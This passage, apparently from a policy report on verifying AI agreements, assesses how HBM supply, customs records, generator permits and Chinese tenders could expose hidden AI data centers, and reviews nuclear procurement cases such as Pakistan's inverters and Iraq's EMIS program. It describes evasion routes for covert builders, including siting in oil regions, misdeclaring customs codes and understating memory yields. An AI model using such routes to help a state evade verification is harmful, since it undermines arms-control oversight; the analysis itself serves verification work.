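| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, not HBM | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile, including stacks saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

The total of 1.5 million units matches the number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship, but this doesn't confirm how many units use memory from each source.

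The estimate of smuggled HBM is the weakest. Analysts suspect two of Samsung's distributors of selling restricted HBM to China. Both publish monthly revenue, and Epoch AI treats any unusual increase as income from smuggling. It converts that income to memory at $15 per GB and assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. The distributors could have earned the extra money from legal sales, and other smugglers may not publish their revenue. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

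Even with these uncertainties, the method works well for comparing Huawei with Nvidia, which was its original purpose. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and the top of its range is 6%. Finding a hidden cluster takes much more precision, because one reference cluster equals 11% of Huawei's estimated output, which is well within the uncertainty.

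### Monitoring HBM production under an agreement

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring HBM production as part of a system that would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. The small number of HBM makers is a strong argument for this. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work even for small clusters, because it follows each chip individually. They argue that if monitoring failed, an agreement could halt production at the few factories involved. CXMT's progress adds a fourth HBM maker, but inspectors could still cover all of them.

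Inspectors would have to verify yields as well as shipments. A maker with a true yield of 30% could report 20%, call a third of its good stacks defective and send them to a hidden program. If the larger companies' average yield is 70%, understating it by even one percentage point would hide about 1.3 million stacks a year, enough for two reference clusters of H100s. Inspectors would need to test rejected stacks and watch the maker destroy them.

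A state could also make HBM secretly inside an ordinary memory factory. A wafer holds roughly 500 HBM memory dies, so at a 25% yield the 800,000 stacks for a cluster of 950DTs would take about 50,000 wafers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be able to process 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 50,000 wafers would use less than five days of its capacity.

The tools that turn ordinary dies into HBM stacks are easier to monitor than the wafers. The 2024 US rule already covers some machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, and a verifier could compare sales of such machines with declared HBM production lines. This comparison will become harder if China makes its own machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura and two other Chinese companies are developing tools to assemble HBM.

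The next table rates HBM and these tools on the five tests, for a builder who makes new accelerators.

| Item | Few suppliers | Long warning | Specific to AI | Hard to avoid | Visible from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM from the three largest makers | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes, unless smuggled |
| HBM from Chinese makers | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Not if used in China |
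| Tools for stacking HBM | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only by buying finished HBM | If imported |

AI chips can do without HBM to some extent, as Huawei has already shown with the 950PR. That chip would account for about 43% of Huawei's computing capacity in 2026, or nearly four reference clusters, and none of this capacity would appear in HBM records. Its memory probably resembles LPDDR, the type used in phones and laptops, which is too common to track. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of computation for each byte of memory traffic. Training also processes many words at once, so the slower memory may handicap a covert training cluster less than it would a service that generates text.

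Stacks bought before an agreement would be especially hard to find. The 500,000 stacks for a cluster of H100s take up about 40 liters without their trays and could fit in a small storeroom, so searching buildings would have little chance of finding them. Inspectors would have to estimate the stockpile by comparing the makers' past sales with the accelerators that each country declares.

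## Customs records, permits and tenders that have exposed real data centers

Some purchases of data center equipment leave records that outsiders can read. Customs offices log imports, environmental agencies issue permits for generators, and public bodies advertise contracts. Journalists and researchers have used these records to study real data centers, and their results give some idea of what a verifier could learn without suppliers' private files.

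### xAI's imported transformers

Ocean carriers issue bills of lading, which name the sender and recipient of a shipment and describe the cargo. According to Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, bills of lading in the trade database Datamyne list at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to CTC Property LLC from October 2024 onward. CTC Property is an xAI affiliate that manages xAI's Tennessee data center. The shipments weighed 2,218 tonnes and came in 1,069 packages.

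The public already knew about the data center and CTC Property, and xAI had publicized its purchase of transformers from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean company. The customs records revealed that xAI was also buying Chinese transformers, and roughly how many.

The shipments' weight allows a crude estimate of capacity. A 2.5 MVA transformer typically weighs about 6 tonnes and an 85 MVA one about 110 tonnes, so the reference cluster's 67 small transformers and two main ones would weigh about 620 tonnes. The shipments could supply three or four such clusters. This estimate could easily be off by half, because large transformers often travel without their oil and many of the packages probably held radiators and other parts.

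These records came too late to provide early warning of the original cluster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates the launch of Colossus 1 to August 2024, two months before the first shipment. The transformers may have gone to the expansion of Colossus 1 or to Colossus 2.

Oligarch Watch also knew which company to look for. A covert buyer would import through a company with no visible link to the project, so a researcher would have to try to explain every large shipment of transformers.

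### What trade databases and customs codes miss

US customs makes the cargo lists of arriving ships public, and companies such as Datamyne sell searchable copies. The public lists don't cover cargo that arrives by plane, truck or train. Most transformers from Mexico, a major supplier, probably cross the border by road or rail, so ship records would miss them. Accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and optical transceivers are light and expensive enough to send by air. These records are therefore most useful for finding heavy equipment from overseas, such as transformers, turbines and chillers.

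Even customs records of a shipment by sea may not identify the buyer. An importer can ask US customs to keep its name out of the public files, and the recipient on a bill of lading may be a freight forwarder or a contractor. Many governments, including China's and those of the European Union, publish only totals for each product and trading partner. These totals might reveal an unusual purchase only if the buyer is in a small country that rarely imports large transformers.

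Customs codes are also too broad to identify data center equipment. Nearly all trading countries use the same six-digit codes, from a list called the Harmonized System.

| Equipment | Six-digit code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | 8504.23 | All oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA |
| Smaller oil-filled transformers | 8504.22 | All those from 650 kVA to 10 MVA |
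| Backup diesel generators | 8502.13 | All diesel generating sets above 375 kVA |
| Gas turbines | 8411.82 | All sizes above 5 MW, except jet and propeller engines |
| Network switches and transceivers | 8517.62 | Most equipment for sending or receiving data, including home routers |
| HBM | 8542.32 | All memory chips |

The xAI records probably have the same weakness, giving each transformer's category and not its actual rating. Oligarch Watch describes some of the transformers as above 10,000 kVA and others as between 650 and 10,000 kVA, and those ranges match the definitions of the two transformer codes.

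Countries can add their own digits to a customs code to make it more specific. The United States, for example, separates transformers above 100 MVA from smaller ones, although this wouldn't single out the reference cluster's 85 MVA units. Parties to an agreement could create narrower codes for coolant distribution units or 800G transceivers. Those codes would make honest declarations more informative, but an importer could still deliberately choose the wrong one.

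### Counting data centers from generator permits

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air permit from its state or local government before it can install them. Epoch AI says an air permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often includes the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints.

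Developers often try to keep their names out of these files. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says that they operate under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. Cleanview still found hundreds of projects, with state environmental permits among its most common sources.

The largest published count comes from Business Insider (2026), which asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for their permits for data center generators. Reporters traced the company name on each permit to a parent company. The 2025 edition identified 1,240 sites, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a blog post that examines the dataset.

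Amazon doesn't say how many data centers it occupies, where they are or how much electricity they use. But Insider (now Business Insider) used permits to identify 102 Amazon data centers in northern Virginia that were running, under construction or planned. Their emergency generators would have a total capacity of more than 4.6 GW, or about 45 MW per site.

Generator capacity is only a loose guide to electricity use. Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) estimates that all the data centers with permits through 2025 would use between 224.3 and 358.8 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 26 to 41 GW. The gap between the low and high estimates is as large as the demand of 100 reference clusters. The permits also don't show which sites run AI.

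A count based on backup generators would miss a covert training cluster that had none. Power plant permits would reveal some of these sites. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for power plants dedicated to data centers through the end of 2025, far fewer than the 59 captive power projects in Cleanview's study. The difference doesn't show how many permits are missing, because the two totals cover different dates and some of the 59 projects may not have applied yet.

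### Galaxy Helios and other Texas filings

Texas publishes a file of new air permit registrations every Friday. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a promotional post for an infrastructure research service, describes using AI to search the registrations from October 2024 to April 2026 for power equipment outside the Permian Basin, the state's main oil region. The search returned 340 entries under 85 company names. Filtering for little-known companies near existing data center clusters left three.

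One of the three, Galaxy Helios I LLC, filed for 120 emergency diesel generators at a rural address in Dickens County on February 6, 2025, about two weeks after registering with the state tax office. The site was already known because the company's parent, Galaxy Digital, had bought a bitcoin mine there in 2022, but the permit gave an early indication of how large the site's conversion to AI would be. Galaxy's $1.4 billion loan for the project followed in August.

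At 2 to 3 MW each, the 120 generators could supply 240 to 360 MW. That is enough for about two reference clusters, but too little to support the post's estimate of a gigawatt-scale site. The site eventually received approval for 1.63 GW, so the permit was a poor indicator of its final size.

Another filing, from Abilene DC 1 LLC, covered ten gas turbines totaling about 360 MW at the future Stargate site. The company was formed in June 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced Stargate. The post gives no date for the permit, but its number is lower than Galaxy's, which suggests it was filed earlier.

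The last of the three revealed that an apparently abandoned project was still active. Poolside, an AI company, had announced a data center in Pecos County in October 2025, but its fundraising then failed. In March 2026, a new company with a rented mailbox in San Francisco applied to install generating equipment in the same county. The application listed Poolside's general counsel as a contact.

A covert builder could have avoided this search by choosing the Permian Basin, where oil companies routinely install generators. Builders can also put power equipment across a state border from the data center. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Someone who read only Tennessee's permits would have missed them.

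Permit applications can also include a construction schedule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* combined such schedules with construction progress to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 and reach full capacity by September 2027. But companies change their plans, and Microsoft had already paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. In case studies of xAI's Memphis site and a data center in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements didn't always match activity at the sites. It warns against relying only on permits, official timelines or company statements.

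### Generators without permits in New Jersey

Permit records can miss dozens of generators even at a well-known site. DataOne began building a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, in 2025 to provide computing power to Microsoft. Floodlight filmed the site with a thermal drone camera in the summer of 2026 for *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. The footage showed at least 45 of the site's 62 gas-powered generators running, and none of the 62 had a permit.

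DataOne had applied for a permit for more than 30 large gas engines but withdrew the application in May 2026 after state officials found problems with it. The company now plans to use 300 MW of fuel cells and is running the generators until the fuel cells are ready. The state said it had issued no generator permits for the site and was not reviewing any applications.

The state's files that June indicated that DataOne had no generators. Maintenance logs suggest that the first generators started in October 2025, about nine months before state inspectors noticed them on July 29. Neighbors had been complaining about a constant hum since November. A sales or rental record showing 62 generators the size of truck trailers going to one address would have been much better evidence than the permit file.

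The city ordered DataOne to stop work after it moved the fuel cells onto the site without permission. A company in a hurry can therefore leave a gap in the permit records without trying to hide anything, and a verifier can't treat a missing permit as evidence that the equipment isn't there.

### Tenders and investment approvals in China

Chinese public bodies and state-owned companies often buy equipment through tenders (public invitations for suppliers to bid), and local governments publish approvals for large investments. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* combined these documents with company filings and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang.

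This case is the closest to someone discovering a reference cluster from documents. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports, citing Bloomberg, that people familiar with US investigations had not known about the Xinjiang construction. The approvals date from the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, so anyone could in principle have found them seven to nine months before Bloomberg's article. Bloomberg confirmed that one of the sites, near Yiwu, was under construction.

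The documents could not show whether the builders would get the chips. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many restricted processors, and Nvidia argued that smuggled products were unsuitable for data centers on that scale, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Orders for other equipment would have helped show whether the developers were serious, because a developer who only wants to impress local officials has no reason to pay for 150 MW of transformers and chillers.

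Some tenders specify the chip model, quantity and delivery date. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers in December 2025. In a July 2025 tender, a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu asked for 48 servers containing 384 H200s, to be delivered by the end of the year. In October, another company filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom by March 2026. Both projects are far smaller than the reference cluster.

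The largest tender in the review, from June 2025, was for a 20,000-petaflop computing center in Xinjiang with more than 8,000 H200s, as well as Huawei accelerators and desktop graphics cards. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or a quadrillion operations per second, at 16-bit precision. If the tender's figure is also for 16-bit precision, the center would have about a fifth of the reference cluster's capacity.

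Contracts can also show who supplies and uses a data center. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in 2024 and 2025 government documents on data center projects in Xinjiang. It also mapped the suppliers and customers of China Telecom's subsidiary there, which operates at least four data centers. As with the other tenders, the specifications don't show what equipment was delivered.

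### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei held a public groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, for its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, so nobody needed a tender to discover this data center, one of China's largest for AI. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported that it would cover 398 hectares and include its own substations.

The announcement didn't show how much AI capacity the campus would have. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it now has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines satellite images of the cooling equipment with data on Huawei's chip sales. Cottier and Bye believe that only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed that capacity.

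Documents provided details that the images could not. Huawei's own material indicated that the campus uses servers designed for training and running large models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites a local government announcement that a completion filing for one building went through around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers, so it expects that building to start operating in December.

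Construction began in all three zones of the campus at the same time, and their buildings look almost identical, but one zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye doubt it holds powerful AI chips. They could see how few there were only after the equipment was on the roofs. A verifier with the cooling orders for each zone could have known this before delivery.

Horinger also suggests that a cluster of Chinese chips would need more equipment than one of Nvidia chips. Its 170 MW of IT power is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.39 kW at Colossus 1. Part of the difference is unused capacity, because about a quarter of the racks in the area are reportedly empty.

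### How early the records appeared

The next table compares the date of each record with the date the data center started operating, or with the delivery date if no start date is available.

| Record | Date of record | Start or delivery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger groundbreaking | October 2023 | First building running by June 2025 | 20 months before |
| Galaxy Helios generator permit | February 2025 | First phase due in the first half of 2026 | 11–17 months before |
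| Jiangsu tender for 384 H200s | July 2025 | Delivery due by the end of 2025 | About 5 months before |
| Completion notice for a Horinger building | September 2026 | Expected in December 2026 | 3 months before |
| First listed xAI transformer shipment | October 2024 | Colossus 1 launched in August 2024 | 2 months after |
| State inspection at DataOne | July 2026 | First generators running in October 2025 | 9 months after |

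Somebody also has to notice the record. The Texas search that turned up Galaxy's permit ran to April 2026, 14 months after the filing. By then, the first phase was due in three months at most. Oligarch Watch published its article about a year after the first shipment. A verifier who checked the same sources every week could avoid nearly all of this delay, and with AI tools such checks take little work.

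Reading customs records faster would help less, because they appear only when equipment arrives. The order for xAI's transformers must have come months earlier, but Oligarch Watch could find no public trace of it. A permit or tender can appear before the equipment ships, so it is more likely to give useful warning.

### What Epoch AI's coverage says about misses

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers shows roughly how much capacity researchers can find using open sources. The estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity that it covers has tripled in about a year.

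| Date | Share of world AI capacity |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15% |
| March 2026 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 46% |

Koopmanschap and Barten use the 15% figure with a world total of 20.2 million chips, and seem to have combined an old percentage with a newer total. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, compares the 5.2 million H100-equivalents in the database with the same total, which gives the 26% for March.

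The size of the gap is uncertain because the world total is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the December figure runs from 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing from 21% to 70% of capacity.

Most of the missing capacity isn't deliberately hidden. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Wider searching and the opening of several enormous new sites probably account for much of the recent increase.

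The gap is still large enough to hide many clusters. In March 2026 the database was missing about 15 million H100-equivalents, or 150 times the capacity of the reference cluster. The missing chips were not necessarily in small buildings. According to Epoch AI, the 96 sites now in the database have a total of 15.1 GW of IT power, so the average site is slightly larger than the reference cluster.

Coverage is probably worst in the countries where a verifier would most need it. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Cottier and Bye's ranking of Horinger among China's largest sites has the same weakness, because it covers only the sites they could find.

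The 46% coverage figure is not the chance of discovering a hidden site, because Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, and then uses permits and satellite images to work out the details. It does sometimes find sites without such help, as when its researchers were looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. A verifier could get a more realistic detection rate by withholding all announcements and news from a team of analysts and counting how many known data centers they found from equipment records.

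### Builders with little reason to hide

The companies in these cases made little effort to hide. Galaxy and Poolside applied through new companies but listed their own staff on the applications. The Xinjiang developers wanted chips that the US government had banned, yet they named those chips in public documents. They needed approval from their local governments and had little to fear from foreign readers.

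Commercial builders also leave public records when they borrow money or claim tax breaks. Galaxy's $1.4 billion loan appears in its filings with the US financial regulator. Texas lists a second Galaxy company, with the cloud provider CoreWeave as operator, in a public register of data centers that qualify for a tax exemption. A government hiding a cluster could avoid both kinds of record by paying from a secret budget and giving up the tax break.

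The American cases also depended on laws that make permits and cargo lists public. A government could exempt a secret site from pollution permits, as many do for military facilities, or stop publishing tenders once foreign analysts started using them. Finding no records from such a country would be very weak evidence that it had no hidden cluster.

An agreement could reduce this problem by giving the verifier copies of all generator permits, import declarations and public tenders above a certain size, including those the public can't see. A government would then have to falsify or withhold records to hide a purchase. If inspectors found equipment that was missing from the files, as happened at DataOne, the omission could count as a violation even before anyone established what the equipment was for.

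## Case histories of procurement monitoring against nuclear weapons programs

Governments that secretly developed nuclear weapons had much stronger reasons to hide their purchases than data center builders in Texas or Xinjiang have. Other governments have watched for signs of nuclear procurement since the 1970s, with mixed results. An order for electrical parts alerted Britain to Pakistan's enrichment program, and a tip led to the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. But every intelligence service missed a huge Iraqi program before 1991, and a decade later US analysts mistook Iraqi rocket parts for centrifuge parts.

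All four cases involve uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 90% for a weapon. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms move toward the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a weapons program usually needs thousands of them.

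### Pakistan's order for inverters

A centrifuge motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the grid supplies, and an inverter can provide it. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls in Swindon for an ordnance factory. According to a British account forwarded in a US State Department memo, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978), officials had reason to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but they let the sale go ahead because they knew of no British law that could stop it.

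By March 1978 Emerson had received another inquiry from Pakistan. The specification had changed slightly, which made British experts more confident that the inverters were for centrifuges. Locke replied that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuge enrichment. The inquiry therefore gave officials valuable evidence before Emerson had a contract.

India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1978), the upper house of parliament, that synthetic fiber plants also use these inverters, and that a German company called TEAM had bought a consignment from Emerson for Pakistan. But a summary of a British government file, *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), describes the order as a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters with specifications that suggested a nuclear use.

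Britain took months to restrict exports of the inverters Pakistan had ordered. In July 1978 a minister told Parliament that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants now needed an export license, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates. That wording did not cover general-purpose inverters. On November 9 the government extended its controls to inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. By then a third of the order had gone to Pakistan, according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1979), and the rest was finished but still in the factory.

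Britain also had to stop Pakistan from buying the inverters elsewhere. A confidential note, summarized in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), recommends approaching other countries that could make them, partly so that Emerson would not lose the business to a foreign competitor. By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 formal requests to other governments to block nuclear-related sales to Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive (2011), which published the diplomatic cables. West Germany was reluctant to jeopardize its exports, and Sweden worried that goods on no agreed list would be hard to control.

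These efforts delayed Pakistan's program but did not stop it, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1981, a US official judged the efforts relatively successful against enrichment, although 1,000 centrifuge bellows from France had got through. Another summary from the British file, *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), helps explain why the program continued. Pakistan already had similar inverters and engineers trained to maintain them, and it knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics company make more.

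### Centrifuge parts on the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment program, later sold the technology to other countries. Libya was buying a complete centrifuge plant from his network. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, about half a dozen key workshops made or assembled the components. No single supplier therefore needed to see the whole project.

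One of those workshops was Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia. In August 2003 it shipped five containers of centrifuge parts to Dubai, where someone relabeled them "used machinery" and transferred them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which reproduces a newspaper account, says the CIA had penetrated the factory and satellites tracked the shipment. US officials gave a slightly different account in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003), saying American and British intelligence discovered the cargo in late September.

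The ship's German owner cooperated, and on October 4 the BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in Italy. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. The officials must have already known which containers held the parts, because the shipping papers showed only used machinery bound for Libya.

Business records might have helped somewhat earlier. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* reproduces an invoice to Urs Tinner, the engineer who oversaw production at the Malaysian factory, dated June 2002, 16 months before the ship stopped at Taranto. But an invoice from a metal supplier to an engineering company would have meant little to anyone who did not already suspect Tinner. Accounts of when he became a CIA source range from 2000 to 2003.

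The interception led to a raid in Johannesburg that uncovered a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, and it helped persuade Libya to give up its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. But intelligence agencies missed another shipment from the same network. Business Recorder reports that centrifuge components from Turkey reached Libya in March 2004, and that inspectors found out because Libya told them.

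### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq's main enrichment program before 1991 used electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method from the Manhattan Project. An EMIS machine accelerates uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter ions more sharply, so the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different collectors. Other countries considered the method obsolete, and export controls did not cover the equipment.

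Davis and Kay, who had both served as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, put the value of Iraq's whole nuclear effort at $5 billion to $10 billion in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). They thought the electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, could have produced 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year at full capacity, enough for one or two bombs. By the time of the war, 8 of the planned 70 separators were running.

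Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement* explains how Iraq bought the equipment without attracting attention:

- **Iron for magnets.** Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes. Iraq ordered the pieces in rough form and finished them itself. One foundry received an order for six pieces from an Iraqi state company and, at about the same time, an order from a European company that included six identical ones.
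- **Power supplies.** Tarmiya needed almost 1,500. Iraq worried that such a large order would alarm foreign governments, so it bought about 40 from seven companies and copied several of the designs.
- **Copper conductors.** A Finnish company supplied hundreds of tonnes of hollow copper conductor so specialized that the Iraqis feared it would give them away. The company never seemed to suspect anything.
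- **Graphite.** Iraq bought the grade just below nuclear grade, which needed no export permit.

Iraq also gave a false end-use declaration. In December 1988 it agreed to buy six power supplies from Universal Voltronics, an American company, and certified that they were for radio-frequency equipment and high-voltage testing. The company accepted this because the general specifications fitted those uses. But an expert might have noticed that five of the six had the voltage stability that EMIS requires.

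Tarmiya's electrical equipment is the closest nuclear precedent for a hidden data center. Davis and Kay describe a 175 MW substation, slightly more than the reference cluster needs, and about 130 transformers of 1 MW each beside the main building. The amount of power and the layout helped inspectors work out the building's purpose, but only once they could walk through it after the war.

Suppliers had a plausible explanation for all this equipment. Iraq told the Yugoslav company that built Tarmiya that the site would house heavy machine tools for military production. The company arranged the electrical supply, with Siemens among the main suppliers. The builder's staff could not enter the buildings after handing them over. They noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept consulting someone else and wrongly concluded that a Western European company was behind the project.

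Iraq avoided detection partly because of foreign experts' assumptions. Davis and Kay say that intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent specialists had all overlooked electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). They leave open whether the quantity of ordinary equipment alone should have raised suspicions.

Export controls did influence Iraq's choices. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they expected the purchases to attract attention. Iraq had less trouble with the controls on centrifuge equipment. Inspectors found plenty of controlled materials from Western suppliers and machines with fixtures made specifically for centrifuge parts. Licensing was not much of an obstacle elsewhere either. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that the United States approved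 more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, mostly goods with a claimed civilian purpose.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. They obtained samples when authorities overseas seized a shipment. The tubes were 81 mm in diameter and made of 7075-T6, an alloy strong enough for centrifuge rotors.

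The agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. The CIA thought they were most likely for centrifuges and called them "compelling evidence" that Iraq had restarted enrichment. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. The Army's experts on conventional weapons sided with the CIA, saying the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. A presidential commission later reviewed the dispute.

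The Army's experts were wrong. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, and Iraq had declared its use of the alloy to the IAEA in 1996. The Department of Energy had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the two main Army analysts did not know them. In September 2002 the CIA turned down an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

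The quantity should also have made analysts more cautious. Making one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this inefficient size. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, presumably counting more than one rotor per tube. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country with a secret program had ever run that many.

The failure to find the EMIS program made this mistake more likely. The commission describes analysts who feared another surprise like the one in 1991 and fitted the evidence to their assumption that Iraq would rebuild its program. The CIA also dismissed the rocket explanation as a probable cover story, and by that reasoning an innocent explanation could do little to clear Iraq.

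Iraq was also trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, which seemed to support the CIA's view because a centrifuge plant would need all of them. But these items had other uses, and the IAEA found that Iraq had put its earlier magnets into missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. Several ambiguous purchases can therefore look like independent confirmation when the interpretation of each one depends on the same assumption about the buyer.

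Within months of returning to Iraq, inspectors correctly concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Its inspectors had examined design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, and interviewed Iraqi staff. From these, they learned that the tolerances were unusually strict because committees had changed them several times while trying to fix a struggling rocket project. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own investigators afterward found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

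Iraq had nevertheless broken UN sanctions by trying to buy the tubes. A purchase can be illegal, secretive and technically suitable for a banned program and still be unrelated to one. A more basic danger of relying on documents is that they can be forged. The IAEA's investigation compared papers about an alleged uranium sale from Niger with genuine government correspondence and established that the papers were forgeries.

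### What led inspectors to hidden facilities

Inspectors have rarely found secret nuclear facilities through their own routine work. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, it looked mainly or only because national intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War, and Davis and Kay say intelligence from member states also helped inspectors choose their targets.

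Purchase records may still be useful despite this finding, because intelligence agencies also monitor purchases and seldom reveal what led to a tip. But the finding suggests that inspectors with only official declarations and trade data would miss a lot. Nearly all of Baker's cases predate or fall outside the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA much wider access, so they are weaker evidence of what inspectors can find with that access.

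Purchase records have been more useful for checking a government's explanation once inspectors already suspected it. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the suspected reactor site in 2007. These inconsistencies supported the IAEA's conclusion that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

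### Institutions that monitor nuclear purchases

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, maintains common lists of goods that need an export license. Its original list covered only equipment made specifically for nuclear use, so it missed Pakistan's inverters. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. A member that refuses to export one of these goods notifies the others, so that the buyer can't simply go to another country. Under the guidelines, members should also be cautious toward countries where organizations have received refusals from more than one member (copy published by the Turkish research center EDAM, 2012).

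Lists reflect what governments already know to look for, and builders can choose unlisted items. Catch-all rules, which the group added to its guidelines in 2004, cover this gap by requiring a license for any item that the exporter knows, or the government warns, may be for a nuclear weapons program. Such a rule would have let Britain stop the inverters in 1976, when officials were suspicious but had no legal power, but it would not have stopped Iraq's power supplies, because nobody suspected the buyer.

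The Khan network also exposed a gap at the IAEA, which had been organized around individual facilities and states. In November 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to combine all its information on procurement networks. According to another IAEA article, the unit's analysts choose which transactions to examine further, and the agency can then question the state or send inspectors. Georgia Tech's *Matti Tarvainen* lists a talk on the outreach program the agency has run to collect trade data. Participating companies can volunteer information about suspicious inquiries, including those they turned down. Inquiries can give earlier warning than orders, as the second inquiry to Emerson showed.

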